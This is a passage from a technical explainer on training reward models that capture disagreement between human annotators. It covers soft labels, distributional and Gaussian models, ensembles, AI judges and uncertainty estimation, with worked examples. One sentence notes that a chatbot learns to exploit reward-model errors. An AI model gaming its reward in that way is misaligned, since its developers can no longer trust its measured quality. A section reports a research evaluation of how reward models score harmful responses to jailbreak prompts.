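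Response times could also help distinguish careful annotators from those with strong preferences, who look alike in the previous section. In this model, a careful annotator has a high threshold, a, and an annotator with a strong preference has a high μ. Suppose two annotators both pick A 80 per cent of the time. One has μ = 0.69 and a = 1, and takes 0.87 units of time on average. The other has half the strength of preference, μ = 0.35, but a = 2, and takes about 3.5. This calculation assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. The assumption is needed because multiplying a person's strength, threshold and noise by the same number changes neither their choices nor their times.

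Sawarni and colleagues show theoretically that with choices alone, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method avoids this exponential growth. The method also tolerates small errors in the estimated average response times. It did better than training on choices alone in their experiments, including one based on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. However, the researchers simulated all of the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

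In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tested whether response times help predict real decisions. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 42 people chose between two options, each a pair of foods from which they would receive one at random. They trained a small language model to predict a new person's choices from examples of that person's earlier choices. With 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent for people unlike those in the training data, and from 67.5 to 71.0 per cent for people like those in the training data.

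The paper also proves that its method can fail to adapt to a new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This result is specific to the method, which applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the examples. Under the paper's assumptions, unlimited choices by one person on sufficiently varied pairs would determine that person's preferences, so a better method could learn them from choices alone.

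Comparing chatbot responses takes much more reading than choosing between snacks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its annotators needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per comparison, and most of that was presumably reading time. If reading adds 10 units to every decision in the table, the ratio of average choice to average time is 0.092 for a strength of 2 and 0.097 for a strength of 4, so the ratio hardly distinguishes the two strengths any more. A developer could subtract the reading time if it were known, but it depends on the text and the reader.

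*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this problem by comparing times only within one annotator and, for MultiPref, only between responses of similar length. The method assumes that an annotator's faster choices reflect larger reward margins, without assuming how much larger. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data, but it performed poorly with the real times recorded in MultiPref. The researchers suggest this is because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times.

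Agreement between annotators was a much better sign of preference strength than response time. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the MultiPref comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points. The method also matched ordinary training with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. Using the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. For chatbot responses, adding a second annotator currently looks more worthwhile than recording response times. Recording them costs almost nothing, though, and they may be more useful when annotators only have to choose.

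### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per comparison means covering fewer comparisons. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considered this tradeoff for a budget of 12,000 labels, which could cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times with a majority vote. The study treated differences between labels as noise around a correct answer. For preferences, a majority vote would erase the variation that the developer is trying to measure, so the dataset should keep every label.

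The best way to divide labels among comparisons depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For an average over many comparisons, such as how often people prefer one chatbot to another, one label per comparison is best. Suppose half of the comparisons have a choice probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Collecting three labels on each of 4,000 comparisons, instead of one on each of 12,000, more than doubles the sampling variance of the average, because a second label on the same comparison partly repeats the information in the first. Training a reward model is more complicated, but it benefits from varied comparisons for the same reason.

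Clean labels can still be worth some loss of variety. In simulations with 40,000 labels, Sun and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry training beat their classifier only when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three labels, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, so it only just reaches that level and triples the labelling cost.

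Two labels on each of many comparisons are usually enough to measure choice randomness across a dataset. With 2,000 comparisons labelled twice and a disagreement rate of 32 per cent, the standard error of that rate is about one percentage point. Measuring the choice probability of a particular pair takes far more labels. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs. If the true probability is 80 per cent, 25 labels give a standard error of 8 points, which in most cases rules out an even split but cannot distinguish 80 per cent from 70. Three labels per pair are nearly useless, since all three will agree a quarter of the time even when people are evenly split.

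A developer with 12,000 labels could therefore divide them roughly as follows.

| Use | Comparisons | Labels on each | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on varied comparisons | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Separating variation within and between people | 1,000 | 3: two from one annotator, one from another | 3,000 |
| Measuring individual choice probabilities | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |

If the agreement rates are close to those in the worked example, the 1,000 comparisons with three labels would give each rate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The between-person variance would have a standard error of about 0.01, so a variance of 0.09 would be easy to distinguish from zero. At the 10 to 70 cents per label reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the plan would cost between $1,200 and $8,400. The labels in the smaller groups can also be used for training, so the main drawback is less variety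 in the training data. A developer mainly interested in one kind of prompt, such as medical questions, could sample more of those for the repeated labels and weight the results accordingly.

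## Training a reward model to predict a distribution

A developer with several labels per comparison needs a training loss that uses them. The simplest option keeps the Bradley–Terry model but trains it on the share of votes each response received instead of the majority vote. More elaborate methods output a spread of scores for each response, or combine the outputs of several reward models by voting. The important difference is what the spread measures, which often isn't disagreement between people.

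### Soft labels

A soft label, c, is the fraction of annotators who preferred the first response. If P is the model's predicted probability that an annotator picks the first response, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −c log P − (1 − c) log(1 − P).

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability P equals c, the share of annotators who chose the response. If three of four annotators pick the golf joke for the retirement card, training moves the reward margin towards log 3, or about 1.10. Replacing their labels with a majority vote would set c to 1, and the loss would keep falling as the margin grew without limit.

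Soft labels contain no more information than the separate votes. Entering four votes as four comparisons gives the same loss as using one soft label, apart from a factor of four. The two approaches differ only when some pairs have more votes than others, because soft labels give every pair equal weight. Soft labels based on a few votes are noisy. If 80 per cent of people prefer the joke, four annotators will all pick it 41 per cent of the time. This noise does little harm, because the loss is linear in c and the errors average out over many similar pairs.

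Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on soft labels and on majority votes, using four datasets with several votes per comparison. They measured the models' average logarithmic penalty on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data | Majority votes | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| PersonalLLM | 1.23 | 0.76 |

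Soft labels helped a great deal on three datasets and made no difference on the fourth. But only the HelpSteer2 models scored better than 0.69, the score from always predicting 50 per cent. This is possibly because the researchers discarded every comparison with an exactly even vote, which removed the clearest examples of disagreement from training.

The model can represent disagreement between raters only by shrinking the margin between the two cards' rewards. To distinguish a pair that divides raters from a pair they feel indifferent about, a developer needs a model that outputs more than a single reward for each card.

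### Distributional preference learning

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to output a distribution of values for each response. The distribution is meant to show how the response's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging. They built two versions of the method.

The mean-and-variance version is the Gaussian model described earlier, which gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s. Comparisons do not determine the overall level or scale of these values. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice.

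The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced values and outputs a probability for each. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a value drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's, with ties counting half:

P(A over B) = Σ p_i(A) p_j(B) w_ij,

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and w_ij is 1 if value i is higher than value j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice.

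The categorical version can represent divided opinion, which a bell curve cannot. If half of people love the golf joke and half hate it, the model can put half the probability on the highest value and half on the lowest. However, only the order of the values affects the predictions. Spacing them differently would change the variance of every distribution but not the loss, so the variance depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

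Both versions draw the two values independently, although the same annotator judges both responses. In the earlier example, 95 per cent of people prefer the spelling-corrected golf joke over the original. Suppose half of them give both copies a high value and half give both a low value, but everyone values the corrected copy slightly more. Independent draws would predict that the corrected copy wins only 75 per cent of the time, because a quarter of the draws pair a golf-hater's value for the corrected copy with a golf-lover's value for the original. To fit the 95 per cent, training has to narrow both distributions, so the model understates how much people disagree about golf jokes.

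Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

explained variance = V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of the mean values across responses and W is the average variance within a response's distribution. They trained models on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| Training labels | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
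|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered the measure in both versions, so it detects this kind of hidden context. But a score of 0.53 could come from the mean-and-variance model with mixed criteria or the categorical model with a single criterion. The measure also rises if the responses vary more in quality, even if people disagree just as much. A single value therefore doesn't mean much, but a developer can use the measure to compare datasets of similar responses under the same model.

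The researchers used the same models to test whether the spread is useful. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Such an answer can be both helpful and harmful, so a model trained on mixed labels should give it a wide distribution. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers compared a safe response with a harmful one. They scored each response by its average value and, in a risk-averse variant, by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

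The 1st percentile of a bell curve is its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would score −3.7, below the −2.3 of a safe response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Model trained on mixed labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average value | 30.5% | 68.4% |
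| Mean-and-variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model preferred the harmful response about half as often as the standard model, but was two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. When the same model scored responses by average value, it did worse than the standard model, so the improvement came entirely from using the spread. A standard model trained only on harmlessness labels did far better on jailbreaks, preferring the harmful response 3.7 per cent of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

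These results come from scoring fixed pairs of responses, not from training a chatbot. It is also unclear why the harmful responses had wide distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the two criteria, but jailbreak prompts are also unlike most of the training data, and the loss does not prevent a neural network from widening its distributions on unfamiliar text. They state that the method does not aim to capture uncertainty from limited data. That is a fair description of the loss, but it does not guarantee that the trained network's distributions exclude such uncertainty. The clearest support for their explanation is a simulation in which a hidden coin toss affected the value of some options, and the model gave those options wide distributions.

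### Learning from ratings

Ratings have a fixed scale, so they can determine the units of a spread, which comparisons cannot. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s. If the actual rating is R, the loss is

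loss = log s + (R − m)² / (2s²),

added up over the attributes. The first term penalises a wide spread, and the other penalises a narrow spread that misses the rating. They balance when s² equals the average squared error. If four people rate the sincere verse 1, 3, 3 and 5, the best fit is a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.

The predicted spread also includes the model's own errors. Suppose everyone agrees that half of a set of poems deserve a 5 and the other half a 1, but the model can't distinguish the two halves. It will predict a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for every poem, although nobody disagrees. Averaging several annotators' ratings before training causes the opposite problem by removing some of the disagreement that the spread should measure.

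An experiment by Lou and colleagues suggests that the first problem is real. They describe the model's spread as aleatoric uncertainty, but it was much wider on numerical calculations, which they chose as unfamiliar material. People have little reason to disagree about arithmetic, so most of the extra spread was probably ignorance. To measure ignorance separately, they trained three such models with different random seeds and used the largest gap between any two models' scores. This gap was also larger on calculations. Accuracy rose when they kept only the responses with low uncertainty by either measure.

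They also tried a loss that draws a random score, m + as, where a comes from a standard bell curve, and penalises its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over the draws, this loss equals

(m − R)² + s²,

which is lowest when the spread is zero. Nevertheless, this version had the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. It scored 92.9 per cent, compared with 92.0 for a version that outputs no spread and 91.7 for the version trained with the likelihood loss above, all from the same starting model. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random scores made training more robust. They sensibly used the likelihood version to study uncertainty, but this means that their most accurate model is not the one with the most informative spread.

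Nicolai Dorka's concurrent model uses quantile regression, which predicts chosen percentiles of the ratings and doesn't assume a bell curve. For percentile q, written as a fraction, the training loss is q for each point by which the prediction is too low and 1 − q for each point by which it is too high. For the 90th percentile, a prediction that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where nine tenths of the ratings fall below it. With enough percentiles, a quantile model can show that people form two camps. Lou and colleagues argue that their likelihood loss captures uncertainty better, which is plausible if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve.

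Even a perfect prediction of the distribution of ratings would not give the choice probability. Suppose a lenient annotator rates the joke 5 and the verse 4, while a strict one rates them 3 and 2. The averages are 4 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Treating the two ratings as independent bell curves with these values would predict that 76 per cent of people prefer the joke, but both annotators prefer it. They differ only in how generously they rate, and that difference cancels out when each person compares the two cards.

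### Overlapping distributions

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, went back to ordinary comparisons. Their model also gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, but it applies the Bradley–Terry curve to scores drawn from these distributions:

P(A over B) = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z comes from a bell curve with mean r_A − r_B and variance s_A² + s_B². Training estimates this average from random draws of z and minimises minus its logarithm for the actual choice. With no spread, the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

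The paper explains how a reward model can learn a spread from comparisons alone. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the margin grows, so if the model already favours the response the annotator picked, a wider spread lowers the predicted probability of that pick, and training narrows the spread. If the model favours the other response, a wider spread raises that probability, and training widens the spread.

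Changing the margin has much the same effect as changing the spread, so the data barely separate the two. All of these combinations give a choice probability of about 80 per cent:

| Margin between means | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 |

Comparisons with other responses help very little in estimating how much people's values for a response vary. Doubling every mean in a Bradley–Terry model with no spread and giving every response a variance of 3.8 changes none of the model's predictions by more than two percentage points. A developer would therefore need a huge number of comparison labels to tell large variation from none.

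Sun and colleagues did not use the standard deviation as their final measure of uncertainty, because whether it is large depends on how far apart the means are. They used the overlap between two distributions, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

overlap = √(2 s_A s_B / (s_A² + s_B²)) × exp(−(r_A − r_B)² / (4(s_A² + s_B²))).

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 0.61 when their means differ by 2 and 0.01 when they differ by 6. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with a large sample of other responses.

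Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change the overlap, so the arbitrary choice of scale doesn't affect it. But a response that scores far above the rest overlaps with almost nothing, so it counts as certain even if its high score is a mistake. A chatbot learns to exploit these mistakes. The sample also contains responses to other prompts, and we can't learn from comparisons how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another. Adding 6 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it could make all of that prompt's responses look certain.

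The measure was still useful in practice. Sun and colleagues subtracted ten times the overlap from the reward while training a small chatbot. An AI judge preferred its responses to GPT-4o's 54.7 per cent of the time at the best point in training, compared with 49.1 per cent for a chatbot trained with a Bradley–Terry model. Subtracting the standard deviation instead worked less well. The result supports using the overlap as a penalty, but does not show that the overlap measures disagreement between people. A later section covers the paper's tests with flipped labels and unfamiliar data.

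### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues keep the Gaussian model and add the information that comparisons lack. They give each response two extra labels, which they call anchors, showing whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. The thresholds might correspond to "acceptable" and "excellent".

Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the low and high thresholds, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's value exceeds them. Under the Gaussian model,

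q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂) / s).

Write z₁ and z₂ for the points on the standard bell curve with shares q₁ and q₂ below them. The two equations then give

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and people judge two retirement cards as follows.

| Card | At least acceptable | Excellent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf joke | 84% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
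| Sincere verse | 97.7% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

People would split evenly between these cards, but the anchors show that opinions of the joke vary more.

The two labels classify each response as below both thresholds, between them, or above both. The training loss is the usual comparison loss with soft labels, plus a weighted term equal to the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The thresholds must be far enough apart that the two labels aren't nearly redundant, but not so extreme that almost every response falls on the same side. Fang and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, the estimates of both mean and spread converge to the true values at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets.

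In simulations where each anchor label came from a fresh draw of the response's value, the model recovered both the means and the spreads. Even when 40 per cent of the anchor labels were wrong, it did better than a Gaussian model without anchors.

They had no human anchors for the real data, so they scored every response with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or with one of two DeepSeek models used as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for their smallest models, which they trained on all four datasets.

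| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Gaussian | Gaussian with Skywork anchors | Gaussian with DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Anchors usually helped, and in most cases they also lowered the logarithmic penalty on PPE-P. But the improvement may have little to do with the spread. The anchors come from Skywork-Reward-V2, a much stronger model that scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench by itself, and training on them transfers knowledge that the models without anchors did not receive. A fairer comparison would give a Bradley–Terry model the same extra labels.

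A more basic problem is that anchors of this kind may not measure human variation. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, and an AI judge with random sampling turned off nearly always does. If the score falls between the thresholds, the response exceeds the low one 100 per cent of the time and the high one 0 per cent of the time, so the formula gives a spread of zero. The trained model will still learn some spread from the anchors because it can't predict the score exactly from the text, but that spread measures how hard the judge is to predict.

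Human disagreement can still enter through the comparisons. If the anchors fix the means one unit apart and 76 per cent of people choose the better response, the combined standard deviation must be 1.4, and if only 60 per cent do, it must be 3.9. But the one-unit gap comes from the AI judge, and people may see a smaller difference in quality than that. This would also increase the fitted standard deviation and be mistaken for wide variation between people. For PersonalLLM, even the votes come from ten reward models, so the data contain no human variation.

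Anchors from an AI model can therefore set the units of the scores and improve accuracy, but they don't reliably measure how much people differ. Human anchors would be better, and collecting them takes only two yes-or-no questions per response. If only one person answers for each response, disagreement between people would still be mixed with the model's errors, as it is with ratings, so at least two people should answer for a sample of responses. Using anchors for only half of the data would reduce the cost, and Fang and colleagues found that doing so lowered accuracy only slightly.

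### An ensemble of opinions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward models to represent disagreement among people. For a pair of responses, the predicted probability that a person chooses one is the weighted share of models that score it higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this share matches the share of people who prefer that response. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

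Such an ensemble can represent preferences that a single set of scores cannot. In the earlier example, 95 per cent of people preferred the corrected joke to the original, 57 per cent preferred it to the sincere verse, and the original and the verse tied. These four members reproduce all three results:

| Weight | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 45% | Corrected joke, original joke, sincere verse |
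| 43% | Sincere verse, corrected joke, original joke |
| 7% | Corrected joke, sincere verse, original joke |
| 5% | Original joke, corrected joke, sincere verse |

In most ensembles of reward models, disagreement between members is a sign of ignorance. Here the members represent different views, so an even split among them predicts that people will split evenly. On an unfamiliar prompt, though, the members may also disagree because none has learned what people want.

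A small ensemble can estimate the share of votes fairly accurately. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, each with a firm preference on every pair, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 members would keep the typical error to at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form, and also that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt. They also show that a developer can remove members with extreme views with a limited loss of calibration.

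The practical method adds one model at a time. The first learns from soft labels, and each later model learns from the error that remains. If the first model picks the joke and 80 per cent of people prefer it, the ensemble's predicted share for the joke is 20 percentage points too high. Adding a model that picks the verse, with a weight of 20 per cent, would correct this. After adding each model, the method adjusts all the weights.

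On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than the best possible single model that always votes for one response, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. That baseline is easy to beat. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, a model that always votes for A has a squared error of 0.04, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 80 per cent with no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts disagreement better than a single model trained on soft labels.

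The ensemble's members ranked responses differently, so they were not copies of the same model. But treating them as real groups of people would be a mistake because, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, such groups can't be identified from choice probabilities. The ensemble is useful mainly because of what a developer can do with it. For example, a developer could train a separate chatbot on each member and let users choose among them.

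### AI judges that report probabilities

A language model can also act as a judge that reads both responses and outputs the probability that people prefer one of them. Because it compares the responses directly, it doesn't have to fit preferences onto a single scale. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used two methods to train small open models to do this.

When a comparison has several labels, the judge can learn to write their average. When it has only one, reinforcement learning can reward the judge for an accurate probability. If the judge reports p, and y is 1 or 0 depending on the label, the reward is

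1 − (p − y)².

If 80 per cent of people prefer the response, reporting 80 per cent earns 0.84 on average and reporting 100 per cent earns 0.80. Reporting the true probability earns the highest average reward, so a judge can learn choice probabilities even if each comparison has only one label. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but it worked less well.

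Both methods used about 50,000 labels. One judge learned from 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and the other from 50,000 comparisons with one label each. The table shows the average squared error of the judges based on Gemma-2-9B, measured against the share of ten labels that favored one response on new comparisons.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for a probability | 0.126 |
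| Rescaling the untrained model's confidence | 0.084 |
| Training on 5,000 averages of ten labels | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning on 50,000 single labels | 0.076 |

The result fits the earlier argument that varied comparisons are better for training than repeated labels, although the two judges also differed in training method. Even the best error, 0.076, is large and corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Having only ten labels per comparison can account for at most 0.025 of that error. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence, which requires fitting one number, came close to the best result.

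Li and colleagues generated all of these labels with Gemini-2.5-Flash instead of collecting them from people. They used random sampling and a randomly chosen persona for each label, so the variation comes from those two sources. We can't tell from these data whether the personas disagree about the same comparisons as real people do, or as often.

The test on human data doesn't settle the question either. It used 1,000 comparisons with three human labels each, and the judge agreed with the majority 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-4. But the majority is the same whether the labels split 3–0 or 2–1, so the test measures how often the judge picks the more popular response, not how well it estimates that response's popularity.

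The method would work with human labels, and 50,000 of them would cost between $5,000 and $35,000 at the prices in the previous section. A judge trained on them would estimate human choice probabilities, but its single number would still not separate choice randomness from the judge's own ignorance.

### Choosing a method

Soft labels are the best starting point for a developer who only needs choice probabilities, because none of these studies clearly shows that a more complicated model predicts human disagreement better. The other methods make sense when the developer has a particular use for their output.

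| Method | Data needed | What the spread means | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with soft labels | Several votes on some comparisons | There is none, and disagreement only shrinks the margin | Predicting choice probabilities |
| Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons | Variation from hidden context, in arbitrary units and possibly mixed with ignorance | Finding responses on which criteria or people may conflict |
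| Uncertainty-aware or quantile model | Ratings of individual responses | Variation in ratings, including differences in generosity and the model's errors | Predicting quality on a fixed scale |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | Ordinary comparisons | Overlap with the scores of other responses | Penalising uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning |
| Gaussian model with human anchors | Comparisons and two quality labels per response | Variation in people's opinions of a response, plus the model's errors | Telling divisive responses from bland ones |
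| Gaussian model with AI anchors | Comparisons and scores from another model | Human disagreement mixed with differences between people and the AI judge | Improving accuracy cheaply |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several votes on each comparison | The share of people with each preference, though members are not real groups | Offering responses that suit different tastes |
| AI judge trained on probabilities | One label on each of many comparisons | There is none, only a predicted split among whoever supplied the labels | Predicting choices that don't fit a single scale |

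## Estimating what the model does not know

When a reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that someone will choose the golf joke over the sincere verse, adding a range can show how much of the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. A model trained on many similar cards might give a range of 45 to 55 per cent, while one trained on almost no verse might give 12 to 88 per cent.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) starts from the fact that many parameter settings usually fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well. These settings can score new text differently. The common methods find some of these settings and measure how much their scores differ.

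### Four ways to produce plausible scores

A reward model usually consists of a large language model, which turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small "head", which turns the embedding into a score. The cheapest method freezes the language model and trains several heads on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. If K heads give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, then

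r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √(Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1)),

where r is the ensemble's score and u, the standard deviation across heads, is its uncertainty. Where the comparisons provide little evidence, a head's score still depends on its random start, so the heads differ. *RewardUQ* strengthens this effect with a penalty that keeps each head's parameters close to where they began. *AERO* (2026), a recent method for deciding which comparisons need labels, also uses disagreement between heads to measure ignorance, and their average entropy to measure ambiguity in the label.

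With adapters, the members of an ensemble can differ in their embeddings as well as their scores. Low-rank adaptation keeps each large weight matrix of the language model fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million, so it is practical to train several adapters. The formulas for r and u stay the same.

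Dropout gets many scores from one model by switching off a random share of its internal values each time it makes a prediction. The version in *RewardUQ* uses a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation, and scores a response by the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot is to write it after that training than before. Twenty random patterns give twenty scores, and u is again their standard deviation. The developer chooses what share of the values to switch off, and a higher share generally widens the spread even if the data stay the same, so the size of the spread is hard to interpret until someone has checked it against real choices.

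A Bayesian linear head replaces this sampling with a formula. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and before training each weight has a bell-curve distribution with variance 1/λ. The comparisons narrow this distribution into a shape with no simple formula. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights, measures how sharply the fit worsens around them, and substitutes a bell curve with the same peak and curvature:

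H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

u² = zᵀ H⁻¹ z.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted choice probability. The uncertainty of a reward margin is calculated with the difference between the two embeddings in place of z.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, for humour and rhyme, and λ is 1. The training data contain 400 labels on pairs of cards that differ by one unit of humour, and these labels split evenly. No pair differs in rhyme. Each label has a w of 0.25, so the entry in H for humour is 1 + 400 × 0.25 = 101, while the entry for rhyme is still 1.

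| New pair differs by | Prediction | Standard deviation of margin | Range, two standard deviations either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of humour | 50% | 0.1 | 45% to 55% |
| One unit of rhyme | 50% | 1.0 | 12% to 88% |

The predictions are the same, but only the one for humour is based on evidence of a split. *RewardUQ* leaves out w, following earlier work, because H would otherwise need recalculating whenever the weights change. Leaving out w treats each label as at least four times as informative as it is, and would halve the standard deviation for humour to 0.05.

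*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter instead of a head. It treats the score as linear in the adapter's parameters near the best fit, which gives the same kind of formula with the score's gradient in place of z. This includes uncertainty about how the language model should adapt to the comparisons, which a head on a frozen embedding leaves out. The approximation still covers only parameter settings near a single solution.

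### From scores to choice probabilities

*RewardUQ* turns each score into a range from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. The highest plausible choice probability for A over B combines the top of A's range with the bottom of B's:

upper P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(upper r_A − lower r_B)))

lower P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(lower r_A − upper r_B))).

Suppose three heads score the retirement cards as follows.

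| | Golf joke | Sincere verse | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Head 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Head 3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average margin of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of people prefer the joke. With β = 2, the joke's score ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and the verse's from −0.6 to 0.6. The margin could then range from −0.4 to 2.4, and the choice probability from 40 to 92 per cent.

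This range is much too wide for these heads, which predict 71, 73 and 75 per cent. It allows for the joke's score being too low while the verse's is too high, but the heads that score one card high also score the other high. Two standard deviations of the margin give a range of 69 to 77 per cent. When comparing two responses, a developer should therefore calculate the spread of the margins, or of the predicted probabilities, as Gleave and Irving do.

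The same uncertainty about the margin also affects predictions more for some pairs than for others. An error of up to 0.4 in either direction can move a prediction of 50 per cent to anywhere between 40 and 60, but a prediction of 95 per cent only to between 93 and 97. A wide range of scores therefore does not by itself show much model ignorance.

### Scores that drift apart without disagreement

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that each member of an ensemble can add a different constant to all its scores for a prompt, because comparisons don't determine that constant. Suppose one member scores the joke 1 and the verse 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both predict that 73 per cent of people prefer the joke. But the standard deviation of each response's score across the two members is 3.5, and with β = 2 the choice probability ranges from almost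 0 to almost 100 per cent.

Taking the minimum or median score doesn't help, because the member with the lowest constant may supply the minimum for every response. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss,

η (r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

where η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero without restricting the gap between them, so both members in the example would move towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and warns that developers often overlook the problem.

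The penalty applies only to training pairs, so members' scores may still diverge on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who needs an uncertainty for one response can avoid this by subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt before comparing members. The result is the uncertainty about how much better or worse the response is than the reference.

The Bayesian head has a version of the same problem. If a number in the embedding depends only on the prompt, it is identical for both responses and cancels in every difference z⁺ − z⁻. Its weight therefore keeps its prior variance of 1/λ, however much data is collected. This variance adds to the uncertainty of each score but has no effect on any choice.

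### Members that share an error

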